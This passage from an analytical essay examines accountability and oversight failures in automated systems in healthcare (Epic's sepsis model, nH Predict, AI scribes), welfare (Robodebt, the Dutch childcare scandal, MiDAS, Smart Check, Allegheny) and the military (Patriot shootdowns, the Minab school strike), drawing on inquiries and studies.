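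In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson noted that most of the 22 studies tested first-generation models and said that Epic already recommends local validation. The hospital surveys showed that many buyers don't validate the tools consistently.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of a stay

Contractual distance was small in the dispute over nH Predict because the insurer and the tool's developer belonged to the same company. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought the developer, naviHealth, in 2020. nH Predict compares a patient leaving the hospital with past patients to estimate how many days of nursing home or rehabilitation care the patient will need. UnitedHealthcare pays for such care under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance program for older people.

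In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealthcare, alleging that it had used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). The case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the software's estimates.

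STAT reported the same month, citing internal documents, that managers had set a target for naviHealth's staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's whole caseload, short stays could offset a long one, but the employee would then have a reason to look for short stays. Staff were formally allowed to recommend more days, and a physician had to sign any denial, but with a target that tight, staff who recommended more days would risk missing it.

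UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and says physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both accounts could be literally true, because a tool that does not formally make coverage decisions can still determine them if managers measure staff by how closely they follow its predictions.

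The most widely repeated claim about the case is that the software has a 90 percent error rate. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about one policyholder in 500 appeals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be applied to the other 499. It also does not measure how often the predicted number of days was wrong.

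A 2024 Senate inquiry produced firmer numbers on denials, but not on the software's accuracy. Using company records, the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years. The staff also found that a company working group had met to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. UnitedHealth replied that the report mischaracterized Medicare Advantage and its clinical practices. The rise in refusals fits the plaintiffs' account, but the inquiry did not establish how much of the rise nH Predict caused.

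The courts have also not decided whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, wrote in late September that the suit had since forced the company to turn over internal information.

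If these accounts are true, the problem was that managers were separated from the consequences of the system's errors, not that they lacked information. The insurer saves money when a stay ends early, while the patient has to pay for further care or go home without it. Managers who held staff to within 1 percent of a prediction were already watching the system's use closely, so more reporting to them would probably not have helped those patients and might even have made the target easier to enforce.

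### Clinical notes that AI writes and doctors sign

AI scribes record an appointment and draft the clinical note. Executives usually buy them, but the clinician has to read and sign each note. Scribes have spread much faster than AI tools that predict or diagnose. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, Obermeyer (2025) told a congressional committee that at a patient's next visit, the doctor might use a scribe but was unlikely to use AI to improve the patient's health.

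*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written consultation notes against the transcripts. The clinicians judged 1.47 percent of the sentences to be invented and classed 44 percent of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also found that 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences contained information that the notes should have included but didn't.

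The notes averaged 29 sentences, so at a rate of 1.47 percent, a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day would have to find eight or nine invented sentences among nearly 600. About four of them would be serious. The burden today may be considerably lighter, because the researchers tested 18 configurations, some of which produced far fewer errors than others, and used language models well behind current ones. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells a scribe, so the study is less independent than the Michigan tests of Epic's model.

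Liability law remains unsettled, but professional guidance puts most of the responsibility on the person who signs. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for harm that follows from their use of AI. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England warned health organizations that there is little case law and that they may themselves be liable for claims.

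Doctors who sign the scribe's notes could become moral crumple zones, blamed for errors they had little control over, particularly if executives justify the purchase by filling the time saved with more appointments. But a doctor reviewing a note is better placed to catch errors than a nurse with a sepsis score, because the doctor was in the room and can check the draft against memory, at least for an hour or two. A hospital could also compare drafts with signed notes and send executives a monthly count of serious corrections, though a low count might mean either that the scribe was accurate or that tired doctors had stopped reading.

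### Systems that clinicians helped to shape

Some sepsis systems have done much better than Epic's first version, and their supporters often credit clinicians' involvement. One of these, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came from Johns Hopkins University. Mirugwe writes that its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed.

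This comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. Every patient in it had an alert, and clinicians were not assigned at random to respond quickly or slowly. Wards with more staff may answer alerts sooner and also save more patients for other reasons. The result is also stronger evidence about the value of a quick response than about the effect of who designed the system. Mirugwe considers clinicians' involvement in the design a major reason for TREWS's success, but accepts that TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data, definition of sepsis, setting and institutional support.

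One of the works that Mirugwe cites on clinicians' involvement is about a different system, Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's own clinicians and data scientists built for the hospital's emergency department. Nurses from the rapid response team watch a dashboard of at-risk patients and phone the emergency doctor about those who need attention. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the system with Elizabeth Anne Watkins and found that it depended on work that its designers had not fully anticipated. The nurses had to learn when to call a busy doctor and how to present a prediction that they could not explain.

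Making alerts an official part of a nurse's job, with time set aside for them, costs money, but a nurse without that time has to fit them between other tasks. Duke and Johns Hopkins also have research staff, detailed data and senior leaders willing to pay for several years of development. We cannot tell from these two cases whether closeness or resources made the difference, because both institutions had plenty of each. Both cases also became known because they went well, so they have a selection problem, as do the scandals, which became known because they went badly.

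MetroHealth in Cleveland is a more informative case because it bought its model, the first version of Epic's. It is a safety-net hospital, so many of its patients are poor or uninsured. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, MetroHealth clinicians describe studying every step and person involved in responding to sepsis. They then randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to care with or without the early warning system, which alerted pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. According to Epic's summary of the published results (2021), patients treated with the system received antibiotics faster and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment such as excess fluids.

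A hospital can therefore get good results from a purchased model, even one that ranks patients poorly, if local staff decide who receives the alerts and what happens next. The hospital does not seem to need great wealth, but it may need skill, since MetroHealth had clinicians who could run a randomized trial and most safety-net hospitals probably do not. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, rather than a process designed by clinicians with one imposed by executives, so it does not show how much the clinicians' involvement added.

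Hardly anyone has made that second comparison. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) argues strongly for giving nurses a role in choosing and designing AI, but acknowledges that few studies have measured what their involvement adds. It suggests trials in which hospital units adopt a change at different times. Researchers rarely collect the data needed to answer even simpler questions. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 publications on AI and the quality of care and found that only 13 reported any measure of how the system affected staff's work.

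## Investigations of welfare systems

The Australian debt scheme Robodebt is unusually well documented because a public inquiry can make officials hand over their emails and testify about them. Researchers who study hospitals have to rely on the data hospitals will share. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, so we can date many of the warnings about the scheme and often name the people who received them.

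Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. Its software compared two sets of records, divided a person's income into equal parts and applied fixed rules. But the chain from minister to caseworker to claimant was the same as for an AI system, and the error is much easier to follow.

### The averaging error

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had recorded the earnings that recipients declared. The tax office gave it only the totals that employers had reported, often for a whole year. When the two did not match, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period.

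Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing. They declare everything correctly. Averaging spreads their A$26,000 income evenly over the year, so they appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The software would calculate that this person was entitled to only A$50 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work, and that the department had overpaid them by A$450 each time. It would put the debt at A$5,850, although the person owed nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, in this case A$585.

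Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same wage throughout the period, but many benefit recipients have incomes that vary. The department had matched its records with the tax office's for years and knew that a mismatch did not prove an overpayment. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, requiring employers to provide details. Robodebt was meant to cover about 867,000 mismatches from three past financial years with as little staff involvement as possible.

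The recipient now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Like the Dutch agency that collected speeding fines, the department left a telephone number off its letters, which it did to push people online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging. The scheme therefore used averaging routinely, but the 76 percent is not an error rate, because some of these people may have owed money.

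### What ministers knew before the launch

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. The scheme started in mid-2015, so the first warning came before it had harmed anybody.

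In February 2015, two ministers received a briefing that included Social Services' view that the plan would need a change in the law. One was Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. On February 20, he agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for cabinet indicated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

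A cabinet committee approved the plan for Robodebt on March 25. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the plan was one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget, so the other ministers had little chance of noticing what the proposal left out. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

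The responsible minister, Morrison, was several levels above the compliance officers but knew about the main legal problem five weeks before the approval. The Royal Commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had apparently reversed. The Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes this finding at length, along with the commission's description of pressure for savings that "filtered down the management hierarchy".

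The anti-corruption commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says this was because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. The two commissions answered different questions, since a minister can fail to make an obvious inquiry without being corrupt. Thompson holds that ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known, and by that standard the Royal Commission's question is more relevant to oversight.

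### Warnings once the letters went out

In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week. By December, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister for human services that month and explained why averaging produced errors.

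The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000, or 81 percent of the total, under the later versions of the scheme. If the government had abandoned Robodebt when the problem became public, most of these reviews would not have happened.

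Some operators had recognized the error too. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, bypassing every management level between them. According to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*, Taylor wrote that Campbell was being misled about averaging and that the department was raising debts that did not exist. The department carried on with the scheme, and Taylor resigned that July. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions from other staff who said that they and their bosses had known the scheme was illegal. These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's because she, unlike the anonymous staff, testified in person.

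The tax office, which supplied the data, also warned the department. In a 2017 email quoted in InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022), a tax office director asked the department to "cease and desist" from using the data until it had given assurances about how it was using them, but the department insisted on continuing.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won. Tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove overpayment. The department complied in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. Under its own arrangements, it had to refer decisions it disagreed with to Social Services, which could have considered an appeal to a higher level. The department generally did not refer them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not easily learn that someone with the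 same problem had won.

One of these cases did reach Social Services in 2018, and the department asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In August the firm sent a draft advising that the law did not permit the department to determine benefits by averaging employers' figures. Social Services did not act on the draft or ask for a final version, and Robodebt continued for another 15 months.

Alan Tudge, who became minister for human services in February 2016, heard the public criticism of the scheme and tried to counter it. The Royal Commission found that he had used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage this criticism, and called this an abuse of his power.

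### How the scheme survived outside scrutiny

Australia also had a watchdog with no stake in the savings, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Robodebt in January 2017. That month the Department of Human Services paused the scheme to fix some of its problems, so the department evidently had the power to stop it.

Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court decision to support this. Social Services gave the Ombudsman the new opinion but not the 2014 one. When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said that the scheme had since changed to address the lawyers' concerns. According to the Royal Commission, this was untrue.

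In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Department of Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to the report. The scheme then resumed, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report whenever journalists, academics or the opposition questioned the scheme's legality. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission's view that the investigation "did more harm than good". The Ombudsman was independent, as Thompson recommends, but relied on the departments under investigation for information.

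Other outsiders had little more success. When the government's Digital Transformation Agency was asked to look at the online system in January 2017, it had four days for work it had expected to take four weeks, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The agency asked the department not to present its involvement as an endorsement. The department also hired the consultancy PwC but never took delivery of the critical report PwC prepared.

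### Deliberate concealment

The inquiries found several instances of officials who knew the truth but said something else. Distance could explain why an executive does not hear about an error or has little reason to care, but it does not explain these cases.

The anti-corruption commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found in March 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they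 had made to it would not be admissible in a criminal court.

A separate disciplinary inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), covered ordinary duties as well as dishonesty. It found that 12 of the 16 current and former officials it examined had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

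| Duty breached | Number of breaches |
|---|---|
| To act with care and diligence | 42 |
| To uphold the public service's values, integrity and reputation | 38 |
| To behave honestly and with integrity | 10 |
| Not to give false or misleading information in response to an official request | 7 |

Most of the breaches therefore concerned care or general standards, which is consistent with busy people failing to look. But seven of the 12 officials had breached at least one of the two rules on honesty and false information. The inquiry did not generally have to prove intent to find a breach, so these seven did not necessarily lie. At least one official did lie, by changing a document for senior officers to give them a false impression.

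Nearly all of the officials who offered their workload as an excuse were senior executives, whose position resembled that of the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The taskforce accepted that such people have to delegate, but not that they can delegate their accountability. It also repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their peers, their own bosses and their junior staff, a clear example of the problem of many hands. Only four of the 12 were still public servants, and their sanctions ranged from reprimands to demotion. The law provided no way to sanction the others.

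Distance may have made the deception easier. Withnell could mislead Social Services because its officials relied on another department to tell them what the scheme would do, and Wilson could mislead the Ombudsman for a similar reason. But an extra reporting line would not necessarily have helped, since an official willing to mislead the people drafting a cabinet submission could also have falsified a monthly report.

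The Royal Commission made recommendations on both problems. To shorten informational distance, it recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials, and a requirement that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. To make concealment harder, it recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice about the need for new legislation, and that departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

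### The end of Robodebt and its cost

In 2019, two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court, which forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. In the first case, government lawyers advised the department in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The department then recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also asked for the opinion of the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. In November, about five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

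By then, according to Beach, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. It later refunded the money, canceled the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. After the Royal Commission published evidence of what officials had known, claimants reopened the case, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

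Taxpayers paid these sums, not the people who approved the scheme, and the payments came late. Under the new settlement, many eligible recipients can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or an individual assessment that may bring more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individual payments, more than 13 years after cabinet approved the scheme. Some losses have no remedy, such as deaths to which a Robodebt contributed. The settlement includes a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way.

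While Robodebt was running, the authorizer's share of the losses (*s* in the earlier inequality) was close to zero or even negative, because false debts that people paid appeared in the budget as savings. Compensation eventually raised the government's share, but by then different ministers were in office.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. For years, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back if parents could not document part of their costs. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a €200 payment to the childminder might owe the full €10,000. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

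Machine learning contributed to this scandal but did not cause all of it. From 2013, the tax administration used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. But the model only selected people for checks. The ruinous debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, and many of the affected parents came under suspicion because human investigators had targeted their childcare agency.

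There were also more authorizers than in Australia. Parliament passed the law, the tax administration interpreted it harshly under successive ministers, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until October 2019. A parliamentary committee criticized all of them in its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The report described political pressure to fight fraud and an expectation that the anti-fraud work would pay for itself, which gave the tax administration a reason to keep reclaiming money. No outside vendor was central to these decisions.

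A lawyer for one group of about 300 parents began challenging the tax administration's decisions in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, wrote a memo concluding that the agency had treated this group wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. The Dutch National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August and also recommended compensation, but the government did not begin to remedy the harm until late 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

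The Dutch Ombudsman found the fault and described it publicly in 2017, which the Australian Ombudsman failed to do with Robodebt. Correction still took more than two years because the Dutch Ombudsman could recommend compensation but not order it. Better information for the Australian Ombudsman would probably have shortened Robodebt, but the Dutch case gives reason to doubt that it would have ended the scheme at once.

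Parents suffered first, through debts, lost homes and broken relationships. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and taxpayers will pay several billion euros in total.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Vendors had a large role in only one of these three failures, that of the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The state's unemployment agency bought MiDAS for about $47 million from a group of companies including FAST Enterprises and SAS, and began using it in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with their employers' and could decide without human involvement that a claimant had committed fraud.

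Some of MiDAS's errors resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked for the first half of a quarter and claimed benefits for the second half would then appear to have hidden their earnings. The agency sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a demand for $5,000 plus interest, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

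MiDAS has the clearest error rate of the three, because the state later reviewed its fraud findings. An early review of about 22,000 fully automated findings reversed 93 percent of them, the figure journalists usually quote. The complete review reversed about 85 percent of some 40,000 automated findings and 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which a person took some part. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all unemployment claims. The gap between the two groups does not measure the benefit of human involvement, because cases were not assigned at random and staff may have received a different kind of case.

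By 2014, claimants and their lawyers were complaining about false accusations. A federal lawsuit followed in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, almost two years after the system's launch. It eventually refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action over the seizures, some of which had pushed people into bankruptcy.

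State law set the steep penalty, and the agency chose to let the software decide who had committed fraud, so the vendors' involvement does not show that contractual distance caused the errors. An inquiry on the scale of the Royal Commission could have established what the agency had asked for, what the vendors had warned about and who tested the result, but Michigan never held one.

### Amsterdam stopped after a pilot

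Amsterdam built a system with a similar purpose and abandoned it before putting it into regular use. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by Guo, Geiger and Braun, describes Smart Check, a model the city developed to score new welfare applications and select some for investigation. The city hoped the model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations and less bias than leaving the choice to caseworkers.

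Officials took many of the precautions that the other agencies had not. They chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics, and paid outside consultants to test for bias. The first version still flagged applicants of non-Dutch nationality too often, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference largely disappeared. They also presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. Its members objected strongly, mainly because they did not want the city to treat applicants as suspects at all.

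The city went ahead with a three-month pilot in 2023, running the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city had spent about €500,000 on development, but the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project late that year.

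The people affected had more access to the authorizer than in Australia or Michigan, but access alone did not stop the project, since the pilot went ahead despite the Participation Council's objections. The most important factor seems to have been a local evaluation whose result officials were prepared to act on. The Department of Human Services had also run pilots of Robodebt, but it launched the online system without properly evaluating them.

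Amsterdam's decision was also easier because the city was not yet relying on Smart Check, and Dutch politicians in 2023 had an obvious example, from a recent scandal, of what could happen to a government that ignored such results. An authorizer equally close to the people affected, but with a promised budget saving and no recent scandal, might have decided differently.

### Overrides in Allegheny County

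In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of possible child abuse or neglect have used a risk score since 2016. The county's human services department commissioned it from university researchers and obtained an outside ethical review before launch. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A worker considers the score and what the caller has said, then decides whether to recommend an investigation. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a supervisor has to approve any exception.

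After launch, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the score's inputs, so workers saw some scores that were too high and others that were too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how workers responded to errors. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores shown and the workers' decisions. Workers did respond to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong. They often overrode miscalculated scores even when this required a supervisor's approval.

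This result is better than the experiments on automation bias would suggest. One likely reason is that the workers could check the score against other evidence, including the caller's account and the family's history in the county's records. A nurse who receives no sepsis alert has less evidence to work with. The workers also made the decision themselves, whereas Robodebt's designers had tried to remove compliance officers from the process.

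The study is also limited because the fault did not affect cases at random, so the miscalculated cases may have differed from the others in ways that influenced the workers. A decision that matches the correct score may still be wrong for the child, since the score predicts what the authorities will do, not whether the child is in danger. Overriding a score did not repair the software, and a county executive would have learned about the fault from the overrides only if somebody had collected them and asked why workers disagreed with the tool.

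### Comparing the five systems

| System | Authorizer and builder | First known warning | Time to correction | Error rate | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | National cabinet; designed and run by a government department | Government lawyers, late 2014, before launch | About 5 years | Unknown | Recipients, then taxpayers (over A$2.4 billion) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parliament and ministers; run by the tax administration | Parents' lawyer, 2014; internal legal memo, March 2017 | Over 5 years from the first challenge, over 2 from the memo | Unknown | Parents, then taxpayers (several billion euros) |
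| MiDAS | State unemployment agency; built by outside vendors | Claimants and their lawyers, by 2014 | Almost 2 years from launch | About 85% of automated fraud findings reversed | Claimants, then the state (about $41 million) |
| Smart Check | City government; built largely by the city | Participation Council, before the pilot | Stopped within months of the pilot | No better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate | The city (about €500,000), and applicants wrongly flagged in the pilot |
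| Allegheny score | County department; built by university researchers | Not clearly dated | Workers overrode many wrong scores case by case; the software took longer | No agreed measure | Families investigated needlessly, and children whom a low score left at risk |

Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch scandal depended on a vendor, so a disaster can happen without one. It can also happen without machine learning. Oversight can fail even when bad news reaches senior people. In Robodebt, a minister, two departments and the head of one of them all received warnings.

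These investigations cannot show how often distant authorizers neglect oversight, or whether close ones do better. Three of the systems are famous because they failed, and the other two attracted researchers and journalists because something unusual happened. Those two contrasting cases also differ from the scandals in ways other than distance. Both systems were local, neither existed mainly to recover money, and their designers had consulted outsiders before using them on the public.

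The correction times are not strictly comparable either. Robodebt's five years start from pre-launch legal advice that the Royal Commission had the power to obtain. Nobody searched Michigan's files as thoroughly, so the first warning about MiDAS may have come earlier than the table shows.

Comparing the Australian department with its own past is more informative. For years before 2015, it matched the same kinds of records under equally remote ministers without raising false debts on anything like this scale, so organizational distance cannot explain the change by itself. The department then took compliance officers out of most cases, multiplied the number of reviews and promised the savings in advance. Those officers were the people most likely to notice a false debt, so informational distance probably grew even though the number of management levels stayed the same. The old and new systems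 differed in too many ways at once to tell how much of the harm came from this greater informational distance.

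## Investigations of military systems

Military inquiries are usually secret, unlike the one into Robodebt, so outsiders learn about them from official summaries and leaks. Two official summaries cover the Patriot, a US air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In automatic mode, the system can launch interceptors unless the crew stops it. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to launch but relies heavily on the software's classification.

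On March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the software of a US battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a signal that the Tornado's identification equipment should have answered with a friendly code, but it did not. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

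The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognize false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but the inquiry found that the rules did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

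On April 2, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), interference between radars had created a false ballistic missile track. Officers at battalion headquarters told a battery to switch its launchers from standby to ready. They had not ordered it to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped all of them, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, as was the Army's training of operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would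 require new displays, software and training. The board also found that the identification equipment performed badly. Exercises had shown this many times, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it properly.

The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. For example, a system that made one fatal mistake per million opportunities would shoot down two aircraft in two million. A trial with a few hundred flights would probably produce no shootdowns, although it might reveal misclassified tracks. Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests had revealed such misclassifications before the war, but that the Army had not changed its training and procedures in response. The Army had also responded to automation by staffing Patriot with less experienced crews and training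 them less.

Patriot's victims belonged to the forces using it, so these institutions were much closer to the consequences of errors than a welfare agency is. The known fault in the identification equipment persisted anyway. Being close to the consequences therefore does not guarantee good oversight, though it may help explain why two governments investigated the deaths and published at least some of their findings.

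### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The best account of the Pentagon's internal inquiry is a September Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the inquiry, summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, President Trump told reporters he thought Iran had done it.

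Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), which also reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives a minimum of 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and at least 95 wounded. In March, a statement by UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (OHCHR, 2026) cited a reported 168 dead, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026), an organization of judges and lawyers, reported at least 175. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives more than 170.

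The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to New York Times reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Bloomberg found that the school appeared to have its own walls and entrances by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the whole compound as a military site.

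One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note had no effect because the analyst had entered it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

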